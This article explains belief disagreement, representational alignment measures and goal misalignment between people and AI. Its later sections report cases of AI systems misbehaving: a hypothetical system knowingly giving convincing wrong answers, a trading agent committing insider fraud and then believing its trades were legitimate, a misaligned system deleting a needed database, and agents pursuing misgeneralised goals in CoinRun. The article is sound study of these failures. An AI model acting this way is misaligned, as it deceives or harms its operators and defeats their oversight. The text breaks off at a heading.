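# Belief disagreement and goal misalignment between people and AI systems

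## Beliefs, representations and goals

A person and an AI system can disagree in their beliefs or have misaligned goals. In a belief disagreement, they differ over what is true. For example, the person thinks that a bridge will carry a heavy lorry, and the system estimates that it will not. In goal misalignment, the system works towards an outcome that the person does not want, even if they agree on every fact about the bridge. Good evidence can correct a mistaken estimate, but a system with the wrong goal can use the same evidence to pursue that goal more effectively. Both problems can lead to the same behaviour. A system that deletes a file somebody needed may have misjudged whether the person needed it, or may have given that need no weight.

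Two agents can also differ in a third way, in how they divide a subject into concepts and relate those concepts before they judge anything about it. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference "misalignment", a word that AI safety researchers mostly use for goals. The terms therefore need careful definition, and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, is a convenient place to start.

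### Probability, utility and choice

Decision theorists model a belief as the probability an agent assigns to a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). They model a goal as a utility, a number attached to each possible outcome that is higher the more strongly the agent pursues that outcome. Machine learning researchers often call a number with much the same role a "reward".

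The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, with formal tools for representing the strength of a preference as well as its direction. These tools assign each outcome a number, called its utility, usually by considering choices between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between losing 10 units of utility for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of some disaster. The disaster then counts as a loss of 100 units, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a utility of 100 is meaningful only in comparison with the same agent's other utilities.

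The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is the action, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and the formula assumes that the action does not affect which state is true. On this account, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Philosophers disagree about how closely real people follow this rule.

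A person must decide whether to delete an old database. Nobody has mentioned it for years, but some program may still depend on it. The person thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it is in use. Deleting it would save 10 in upkeep whether or not it is in use, but would also cost 100 if it is. Keeping it changes nothing, so we give that option a value of 0.

| | In use (probability 0.2) | Not in use (probability 0.8) | Expected utility |
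|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 | −10 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person thinks there is a 0.8 probability that nobody uses the database, but they keep it because the expected loss from deleting it is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which exceeds the saving of 10. They would delete it if their probability that someone uses it fell below 0.1, or if that probability stayed at 0.2 and the harm of a wrong deletion fell below 50.

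### Direction of fit

The 0.2 and the 100 are both numbers, but one is a belief and the other is part of a goal. Philosophers usually explain this difference by "direction of fit". The best-known illustration is from Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957, and is quoted in Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could match word for word, but if the man's purchases differ from his shopping list, the mistake is in what he did, and if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Thompson's *Intention* (1998) describes the same difference in terms of how each person corrects the mistake. The detective changes the list, and the shopper changes what is in the basket.

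Beliefs are like the detective's record and goals are like the shopper's list. If the access logs show a program reading the database every night, the person ought to raise the 0.2. The logs don't show that the 100 was an error, but they do give the person a stronger reason to leave the database alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true or false, from desires, which are satisfied or unsatisfied. Predicting what someone will do requires knowing both. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, one expects him to stay at home, but neither his desire nor the news would support that prediction alone.

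The metaphor is harder to turn into a definition. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith proposed, roughly, that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and to dispose its holder to make *p* true. Sobel and Copp reply with cases that don't fit. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road and still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing. The definition could require that the holder trust the perception, but trusting it is already a belief, so the definition would be circular. Sobel and Copp find much the same problem in definitions based on how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond.

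These objections count against direction of fit as an analysis of what beliefs and desires are. They count less against it as a description of how beliefs and desires usually behave, and Sobel and Copp themselves accept that different norms apply to the two. Still, the puddle and football fan examples suggest that a state's response to one piece of contrary evidence is weak grounds for deciding whether it is a belief or a desire.

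### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson applied a similar distinction to disputes between people in "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", an essay he wrote in 1941 and published in 1948. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he wrote that disagreement in belief concerns "how matters are truthfully to be described and explained", and disagreement in attitude concerns how people are to favour or disfavour them. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their dispositions for or against something cannot both be satisfied. Doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in belief, while two friends planning to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant that the other dislikes.

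Stevenson classed disagreements about what other people want as disagreements in belief. Suppose that A thinks most voters will favour a new tax and B thinks they will not. This dispute does not make A and B opposed in attitude, since both may dislike the tax. Similarly, an AI system that wrongly predicts its user's wishes has a false belief about what the user wants, and that error does not show what the system itself pursues.

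Most real disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and the company refuses. They may also disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford. Their opposed attitudes determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even if true, since it is unlikely to change what either side wants. If the company comes to favor the raise, the union will drop its point about living costs, even if they still disagree about it. Attitudes often follow beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. But Stevenson thought it at least logically possible for two people to share every belief, make no error, and still have opposed attitudes because of temperament, early training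 or social position. He declined to say how likely that was.

Stevenson's 1944 book also describes an onlooker watching a chess expert open weakly against a novice. Either the expert thinks the move is strong, or the expert is being kind and does not want to make a strong one. Stevenson took this to show that the distinction between belief and desire is clear in practice, because one can imagine the expert's beliefs staying constant while the desire to win changes, or the reverse. The onlooker can only imagine these changes, though, and the one move they see fits both explanations.

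Stevenson also held that two people disagree only if at least one of them is unwilling to leave the other's view unchallenged. Later philosophers have mostly dropped this condition, since two people who have never heard of each other can still hold incompatible views. This looser sense of disagreement suits comparisons between people and AI systems, which may hold different views without ever arguing.

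### Do ordinary speakers call a clash of intentions a disagreement?

Many philosophers have assumed that every disagreement is ultimately a disagreement in belief, which would make Stevenson's second kind disagreement only in a loose sense. Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023), in *It's common sense*, tested this assumption in two preregistered studies, filing their plans before collecting the data. Participants read about Buba and Kiki, friends in a community that despises indecision. When two options seem equally good to its members, they pick one arbitrarily and intend to act on it, while still thinking the options equal. Buba and Kiki want to spend the evening together. Buba picks a movie, Kiki picks a restaurant, and each is now willing to do only that.

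The first study recruited 559 native English speakers through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and dropped 202 who failed questions about the story. Of the remaining 357, 203 answered that Buba and Kiki had not changed their view of the options but did end up with different intentions. Of these, 173 (85%) said that the two disagreed about how to spend the evening. The share was slightly lower among those who thought that the friends had changed their view, at 86 of 114 (75%). It should have been higher if people were looking for a clash of beliefs.

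A critic objected that Buba might still have come to believe that they *should* see a movie, and Kiki that they should not. So in the second study, the researchers added to the story that neither friend thinks one option should be pursued over the other, and they asked participants about this. Of 681 participants, 465 remained. Among the 300 who saw different intentions but no change of view about what should be done, 245 (82%) called it a disagreement, compared with 61 of the 112 (54%) who did see such a change.

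The percentages are high, but they rest on one story, told in English to workers on one platform, and about a third of the recruits failed the checks. Kürthy and colleagues ask for replications, and for tests in other languages and with desires and emotions. They also concede that some participants may have thought Buba believed that Kiki ought to go along with the movie. The setting probably raised the percentages too, because the friends have one evening to share and can follow only one plan. Kürthy and colleagues note that when one person likes vanilla ice cream and another prefers cookies and cream, it is far from clear that they disagree at all. A person and an AI system working on a single task are closer to Buba and Kiki than to two people with different tastes in ice cream.

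Even when only beliefs are at issue, people use the word "disagreement" for more than the difference between them. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults for their views on issues in science, religion, politics or morality, and then how much they disagreed with 12 characters whose views ranged across the scale. The ratings rose with the difference between the two views, but other properties of the beliefs, such as how extreme they were, also had a significant effect. "Disagreement" is therefore a poor name for a measured quantity, and researchers who need one use "divergence", the distance between two agents' judgements of the same claim.

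### Representations

A belief, in the sense used so far, concerns one claim. A representation is the set of concepts, similarities and causal links through which an agent models a whole subject and reaches judgements about many claims. In an example from Oktar and colleagues, a person's representation of whether vaccines should be mandatory may include a causal story about whether vaccines come from scientific research or the pursuit of profit, and a rough sense of how dangerous the diseases are. A probability of 0.8 on the claim that vaccines should be mandatory includes none of that. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) uses the example of an alchemist and a chemist, who represent the world in fundamentally different ways. They differ in more than their answers to particular questions.

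A belief about whether the database is in use also depends on how a person represents "use". Someone who thinks of it as people logging in will look for recent logins. Someone who also counts a program that reads one table at the end of each tax year will look at the schedule of automatic jobs. Both can say the database has a 0.2 probability of being in use and mean different things.

Such differences are common among people, who tend not to notice them. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the 2024 article, describes a study in which Marti and colleagues collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words about common animals and politicians. The analysis suggested that between 10 and 30 variants of an ordinary concept exist in the population, and that people wrongly assume others share their own. AI systems can differ from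 people even more than people differ from each other, since they learn from different information, with different computing resources and for different purposes.

Oktar and colleagues include moral commitments and values, such as the importance of autonomy, among the things a representation can contain. That is too broad to be useful here, because a difference in what two agents want would count as a difference in representation, and representations and goals would no longer be distinct. The narrower sense of "representation" excludes values and groups them with goals.

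### The two uses of "misalignment"

Oktar and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that two agents represent the same subject differently. In most writing on AI safety, it means that a system pursues something other than what people want. This second meaning describes a failure of "value alignment", which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) defines as the goal of building a model that aligns with the values of humans. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues call this failure "value mis-alignment" in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023).

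Alignment of representations and alignment of values are different properties, even if one affects the other. Rane and colleagues argue that what a person values depends on the concepts they currently use to understand the world. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports experiments on whether agents with more human-like representations learn human values faster and more safely, which makes sense to test only if the two kinds of alignment are different.

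Representational misalignment is a difference in how two agents represent the same subject. Goal misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want. Divergence is a difference between two agents' judgements, and is distinct from both kinds of misalignment. Its opposite, convergence, means that their judgements are close, whatever produced them.

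## Different judgements and different representations

In 1633 the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo of heresy for believing that the sun is at the centre of the universe. Pope Urban VIII believed that the Earth is at the centre. Oktar and colleagues use the trial to separate two dimensions of disagreement. Galileo and Urban gave different answers to the same question, and they also used different models of the heavens.

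Let S be the claim that the sun is at the centre, and let P_G(S) and P_U(S) be the probabilities, or credences, that Galileo and Urban assign to it. Their divergence is the distance between these credences, whichever is larger:

divergence = |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|

If Galileo's credence was 0.95 and Urban's was 0.05, their divergence was 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. The same subtraction works for estimates of a quantity. In 2011 Minson and colleagues measured disagreement between pairs of people as the difference between their guesses of quantities such as the average income of Israeli families.

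Suppose someone had asked Galileo and Urban whether there would be a solar eclipse on a certain date. Early sun-centred and Earth-centred models implied very different structures, but they gave nearly the same positions for the planets as seen from Earth. The two men would therefore have assigned similar probabilities to most such events, and a researcher who asked only about eclipses would have concluded that they agreed. That researcher would have missed their representational misalignment, which can't be measured just by subtracting one man's probabilities from the other's.

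### Does divergence match what people call disagreement?

Measuring disagreement by subtraction assumes that a gap of a given size counts equally anywhere on the scale and in both directions. Suppose that Casey assigns 0.28 to the claim that climate change is happening, Alex 0.52, Sam 0.76 and Maya 1. Each is 0.24 away from the next. Yet Alex seems to disagree more with Casey, who is on the other side of the midpoint, than with Sam, and Sam and Maya hardly seem to disagree at all.

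Oktar and colleagues tested these intuitions with 238 American adults. Each participant rated three statements from a single field, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants also rated their disagreement with 12 invented characters, four for each statement, for a total of 2,856 ratings. The four characters' views were drawn at random, one from each quarter of the scale.

The researchers then compared statistical models built from four predictors:

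- binary divergence: whether the two views are on opposite sides of the midpoint
- continuous divergence: the distance between the two views
- extremity: how far the participant's own view is from the midpoint
- direction: whether the character is on the participant's side and at least as extreme

Models that included extremity or direction also allowed these predictors to change the effect of distance. Each model's score was its expected log predictive density, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to ratings it was not fitted to. The model with all four predictors scored best, and the table shows how much lower the others scored, with 95% credible intervals.

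| Predictors | Points below the best model |
|---|---|
| Binary divergence | 755.6 ± 85.5 |
| Binary and continuous divergence | 160.8 ± 37.6 |
| Both, plus direction | 165.2 ± 37.5 |
| Both, plus extremity | 13.8 ± 10.8 |
| All four | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from distance, which gained about 595 points over binary divergence. Adding extremity gained a further 147. Adding direction gained about 14 points when the model already included extremity, and nothing when it didn't. The gain from extremity is modest when spread over 2,856 ratings, with the model assigning about 5% more probability to a typical unseen rating. But it is well outside the margin of error, and extremity also helped predict whether participants would call a difference a disagreement at all.

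The researchers tested whether people simply stretch the ends of the probability scale, so that going from 0.75 to 1 feels like a bigger step than going from 0.5 to 0.75. They converted the credences to log odds, which stretches the scale in that way, and the resulting model did 260.9 points worse than the model with extremity.

Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo (2024), in *Are Disagreements Just Differences in Beliefs?*, found much the same pattern with 60 people, who each rated 18 characters on six issues. Participants with extreme views reported more agreement with characters whose views were close to theirs, and more disagreement with those whose views were distant, than the distance alone would predict. Their ratings of how important their beliefs were, how confident they felt and how readily they would change their minds did not improve the prediction.

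Both experiments used American participants recruited online, and both recorded each belief as a single point on a slider. Neither shows why extremity matters. Oktar and colleagues suggest that someone with an extreme view may expect a moderate to differ from them on many related issues too. If so, when people rate their disagreement with someone over one claim, they are partly guessing how much their overall outlooks differ, which the distance between two credences cannot measure.

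### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers cannot directly observe how a person represents animals, but they can ask the person to rate how similar a dog is to a wolf. Psychologists have long treated such ratings as distances, with items that seem more similar lying closer together in the person's representation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses these distances to compare two agents in four steps.

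1. Choose a set of items and present the same items to both agents.
2. For each agent, find the similarity of every pair of items. A person can rate the pairs. For a neural network, researchers usually record the activity that each item produces, as a list of numbers, and calculate how far apart the lists are.
3. Put each agent's results in a table with one row and one column per item. Keep only one half of it, because dog–wolf and wolf–dog are the same pair. With *n* items, this leaves *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers.
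4. Rank each agent's numbers and correlate the two sets of ranks.

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Suppose that a person and two AI agents rate three animals, with ranks in brackets:

| Pair | Person | Agent A | Agent B |
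|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 0.9 (1) | 0.3 (2) | 0.8 (1) |
| Dog–goldfish | 0.2 (2) | 0.8 (1) | 0.3 (2) |
| Wolf–goldfish | 0.1 (3) | 0.2 (3) | 0.2 (3) |

Agent A sorts animals by whether they are pets, so it puts the dog with the goldfish. Its ranks differ from the person's by 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Agent B gives a different number from the person for every pair, but it puts the pairs in the same order, so its correlation is 1.0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines two representations as similar under RSA when they rank pairs in the same order.

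Agent B can differ on every rating and still get a perfect score because the score ignores the numbers themselves. Oktar and colleagues illustrate the reason for this with an example adapted from *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, in which Sarah and Casey experience individual colours differently. What looks red to one may look green to the other. But if both find red more similar to purple than to green, and agree in the same way about the other colours, they can talk about colours and work together without trouble. Mathematically, each colour is a list of numbers in each person's head. Sarah's lists differ from Casey's, but the distances between colours are the same for both.

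Researchers can also use distances to compare systems whose parts don't correspond. One early study recorded a macaque's brain activity with electrodes and a human's with a scanner. No electrode corresponded to a particular point in the scan, so the researchers couldn't match the recordings directly. They could still check whether two images that produced similar activity in the monkey also did so in the human. The same method works for comparing a person with a neural network.

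### How the result depends on the items

Agent A's correlation of 0.5 depends on which animals are in the set. If we replace the wolf and the goldfish with a cat and a shark, the person will put the dog with the cat because both are furry mammals, and Agent A will do the same because both are pets. The correlation could then reach 1.0, even though neither representation has changed.

The same problem arises with real data. In natural photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, so a person who recognises objects by shape can appear to match a network that relies on texture. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* therefore recommends using varied items, including some that separate features that normally occur together, and testing the result on new categories. Researchers can also search for the items on which two representations differ most.

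The scale of the comparison also matters. Researchers can study a narrow subject, such as the solar system, or a broad one, such as the Milky Way, and can compare whole planets or details such as their composition and orbits. Galileo and Urban might have given the same ratings for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. If the list had also included the Earth and the sun, Galileo would presumably have put the Earth near Mars, while Urban would have set it apart.

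The size of this effect is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, therefore used vowels, whose arrangement can be calculated from two resonances of the vocal tract. They compared 27 representations, most of them from AI models, with that arrangement in 15 languages. They wanted to measure the advantage of pre-trained speech and audio models over simple acoustic features, which was 0.0545. But two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. The choice of categories mattered far more than their number, since increasing the number from five to 28 changed the result by only 0.005.

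Coarser categories also favoured the weaker representations. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest gained 0.03. These figures are for vowels, and the finding about the choice of categories is based only on English. Still, they are a good reason to be wary of any similarity score published without a full list of the items.

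The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity has no single definition. It cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that human similarity judgements depend on context and are not symmetric, so people may find X more like Y than Y is like X. If the person in our example had been thinking about which animals to keep at home, they might have grouped the dog with the goldfish too. Agent A's low score could mean that it represents animals differently, or that it interpreted the question differently.

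### One answer or many

If Galileo says that the sun is at the centre and Urban says that it is not, those two answers are enough to show that their credences differ. A single similarity rating shows much less about how an agent represents things. Agent A may have rated dog and goldfish 0.8 because it groups animals by whether they are pets, or only because it gives every pair a high rating. We can tell which only by seeing that it rated dog and wolf lower.

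Three ratings are still too few. Three pairs can be ordered in six ways, and the only possible correlations with the person's order are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of the six orders give 0.5 or more, so an agent that answered at random would do at least as well as Agent A half the time. Khaous and Wisniewski give the spacing between possible scores as 12/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of pairs. The spacing is 0.5 for three items, which form three pairs, and about 0.012 for five items, which form ten. Even with five vowel categories, four of their models received the same score.

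*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a larger study by Du and colleagues, which covered 1,854 objects, or about 1.7 million pairs. People and two AI models (ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long since superseded) looked at three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, rather than rating pairs. Each choice implies that the other two objects are the most alike. The researchers used 4.7 million of these choices, less than half a per cent of the possible sets of three, to derive a description of the objects along 66 dimensions for each group. The models' descriptions aligned strongly with the human one.

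People face the same difficulty when they try to understand one another. Oktar and colleagues imagine a loan officer who gets advice from a stranger, Logan. From one surprising recommendation, the officer can infer only that they disagree about one customer. If Logan keeps recommending loans for customers with low credit scores and advising against loans for customers with high scores, the officer can infer that Logan has a different idea of what a credit score means. Teachers find this kind of inference hard. They are fairly good at noticing when a pupil has a fact wrong, such as which way blood flows through the heart, but much worse at noticing when the pupil's model of the circulation leaves out the lungs.

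### Which measure to use

Step 4 of RSA used ranks, which ignore how far apart the ratings are. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation includes those gaps. With it, Agent B's score stays at almost exactly 1, but Agent A's falls from 0.5 to −0.25. The choice of correlation therefore determines whether Agent A's representation appears somewhat like the person's or slightly opposed to it.

There are several alternatives to RSA. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangement of items in a similar way but starts from a different table of numbers. Procrustes methods rotate one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining difference. Regression tests whether one system's activity can predict the other's. These measures can give opposite results. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* gives an example in which one system uses 99% of its neurons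 for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression would rate the two as identical, because each contains all the information in the other. RSA would rate them as very dissimilar, because most of the activity in one represents A and most of the activity in the other represents B.

That survey, which appeared in a journal in October 2025, recommends using several measures and checking whether the conclusion holds across them. Other work from the same year points in the same direction:

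- *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) notes that RSA and CKA describe the overall arrangement of items, while other measures check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours.
- *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that measures differ in how well they separate families of AI models, and advises researchers to choose one for their purpose and not for its popularity.
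- *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) proposes combining several measures, on the grounds that none is complete.

The disagreement between measures may matter less than this suggests. In the vowel study, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. But the 27 included untrained networks and other controls that were easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the other 16, which were of main interest, the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.91.

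Another worry is that all the usual measures could miss the same difference between two systems. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a training term that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate, and RSA, CKA and Procrustes showed no significant difference between them. Yet the specialised networks were organised differently inside and did worse on heavily blurred digits, averaging 28% accuracy against 32%. Two systems can therefore score highly on these measures, because they arrange the tested items alike, and still reach their answers in different ways or behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

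A model's good fit to human choices can also be misleading. Researchers often adjust a model's representation before comparing it with human choices, for example by giving some dimensions more weight. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, examined this practice with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human responses. They concluded that the model that best predicts people's choices after such an adjustment may not be the one whose representation is closest to people's own.

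Scores that compare people with current AI systems need a reference point. *Aligned Machine* (2026) finds that the similarity scores of models used in search and recommendation differ from judgements collected from the public. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful baseline by measuring how well people match other people. In that study, 211 students and several language models rated 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, on 40 questions such as "Is this sarcastic?".

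They first correlated the models' average ratings with people's, which compares the answers themselves. They then used RSA to test whether the models gave similar ratings to the sentences that people rated similarly. With the more detailed of two sets of instructions, GPT-4's RSA correlations with people ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 across types of sentence, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between two groups of people. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did much worse. With the simpler instructions, its average ratings still correlated significantly with people's, but its RSA correlation for sarcastic sentences was only 0.007. Size alone did not seem to close the gap between models and people, since Google's Gemma models had much the same results at 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters.

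Part of the gap between the two analyses comes from noise in individual ratings. Averaging over many sentences removes much of that noise, while RSA compares sentences one pair at a time, so its correlations would tend to be lower even if people and models represented the sentences identically. The comparison between groups of people shows how high the RSA score could reasonably go. By that standard, GPT-4 came close to people on some kinds of sentence, and Llama did not.

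## Misaligned goals and honest mistakes

An AI system has the same goal as a person if its utilities rank every gamble in the same order as the person's. The utilities themselves can differ, since doubling all of a person's utilities and adding 5 leaves the order unchanged. The goals are misaligned if the rankings differ. In an honest mistake, the rankings are the same but the system has some of the facts wrong.

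Take the old database again, which the person keeps because deleting it would save 10 but might cost 100. Two AI systems would both delete it, for different reasons:

| | Probability that it is in use | Harm if it is | Value of deleting | Value of deleting once it is known to be in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 100 | −10 | −90 |
| Mistaken system | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | −90 |
| Misaligned system | 0.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

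Seeing the access logs would stop the mistaken system, but not the misaligned one, from deleting the database.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most use people's preferences as a stand-in for values, which they do not define. Researchers who offer definitions disagree about which mistakes count as misalignment.

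### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, now known as intent alignment. A system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described a stereotypical bad case in which a system wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing.

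Christiano's model of an aligned system is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise that the employer would mind it. Teaching the assistant more about the world or the employer would make them more useful but no more aligned, because the definition concerns only motives.

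Whether a system is aligned is less obvious when it is wrong about what its operator wants. Suppose a system thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, the system is not trying to do what the operator wants, since it is trying to buy apples. On the *de dicto* reading, its aim is "whatever the operator wants", and apples are only its best guess. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, so the system counts as aligned. This agrees with Stevenson, who treated disputes about what other people want as disagreements in belief. The *de dicto* reading also distinguishes a system that will switch to oranges when it learns of its mistake from one that was after apples all along and will not switch.

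An aligned system would also try to find out what the operator wants. Before leaving for the shop, it would consider how much the choice matters, how sure it is about the apples, and how annoying a question would be. It could misjudge any of these too and still be aligned.

Under the narrow definition, a system could therefore misjudge what people value, act on that judgement, and do permanent damage without being misaligned. People who favour this definition expect a well-motivated system to see the danger and avoid drastic, irreversible steps until it understands people better. Sceptics reply that a system can't tell which steps are drastic without already knowing a lot about what people value. Both sides can accept the definition and still disagree about how safe a system that meets it would be.

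Christiano conceded that both "trying" and "what the operator wants" are imprecise. Knowing the objective that developers trained a system on isn't enough to infer its motives. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but few people are trying to have as many as possible. People also disagree about whether language models have goals at all.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

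Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how the laboratory Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match highly skilled adults at most mental work. They group the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack a power station.
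- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

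The areas are separated by the remedies they need. Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, human or artificial, who may work around a safeguard. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should help: more capable systems, automatic checks on each action, gradual release, and keeping AI out of situations where one error would be disastrous. The DeepMind team therefore expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

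The areas overlap, and progress in one can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment need not do so in principle. For example, an intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, which also makes it useful to an operator who wants to hurt people.

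Only the system's knowledge separates misalignment from mistakes, so the distinction depends on what counts as knowing. Shah and colleagues define knowledge very broadly. They ask whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic, meaning that it was present in the system or its training, so the system could in principle have predicted it. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if a system jokes about death without being told that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake.

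With such a broad notion of knowledge, some sincere errors count as misalignment. In one of the team's scenarios, training rewards a share-trading system for making money and penalises it for insider trading only when it is caught. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. The DeepMind team classes this as misalignment. There is a good argument for this, because the training produced the belief by rewarding successful fraud, and the system may well keep it despite contrary evidence. But the label no longer distinguishes a bad goal from a false belief.

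The boundary is also hard to apply. One of the team's examples of a mistake is an AI system that takes sarcasm seriously and so suggests adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Unlike the funeral, which was hidden from the joking system, the sarcasm was in the text. If a probe could find some trace of the sarcasm in the system's activity, the same error would seem to count as misalignment.

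### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its developers reward exactly the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. The paper's best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's reward was 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

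In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new environment remains capable but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in every training level, so the training did not favour one over the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

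#### Why it was not incompetence

A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has lost its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another. It could observe the penalties, but it kept following the bot and scored worse than if it had stood still.

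The 2022 paper adds a condition to the definition. The agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability.

Langosco and colleagues propose a mathematical test. Let τ be the path that an agent takes. They compare two probabilities: that something pursuing a reward would produce τ, and that a "device" following a fixed rule would. The first is

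p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

where *R* ranges over possible rewards and η(R) is the prior probability of each. The second is the same sum over possible devices. They tried the test on a small grid. One path led to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that its maker was pursuing something. Another came from a policy that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere, and here the probability was only 0.07. The researchers note that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. It also has no term for beliefs, so it cannot distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has the right goal and is looking in the wrong place.

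#### Why it was not a false belief

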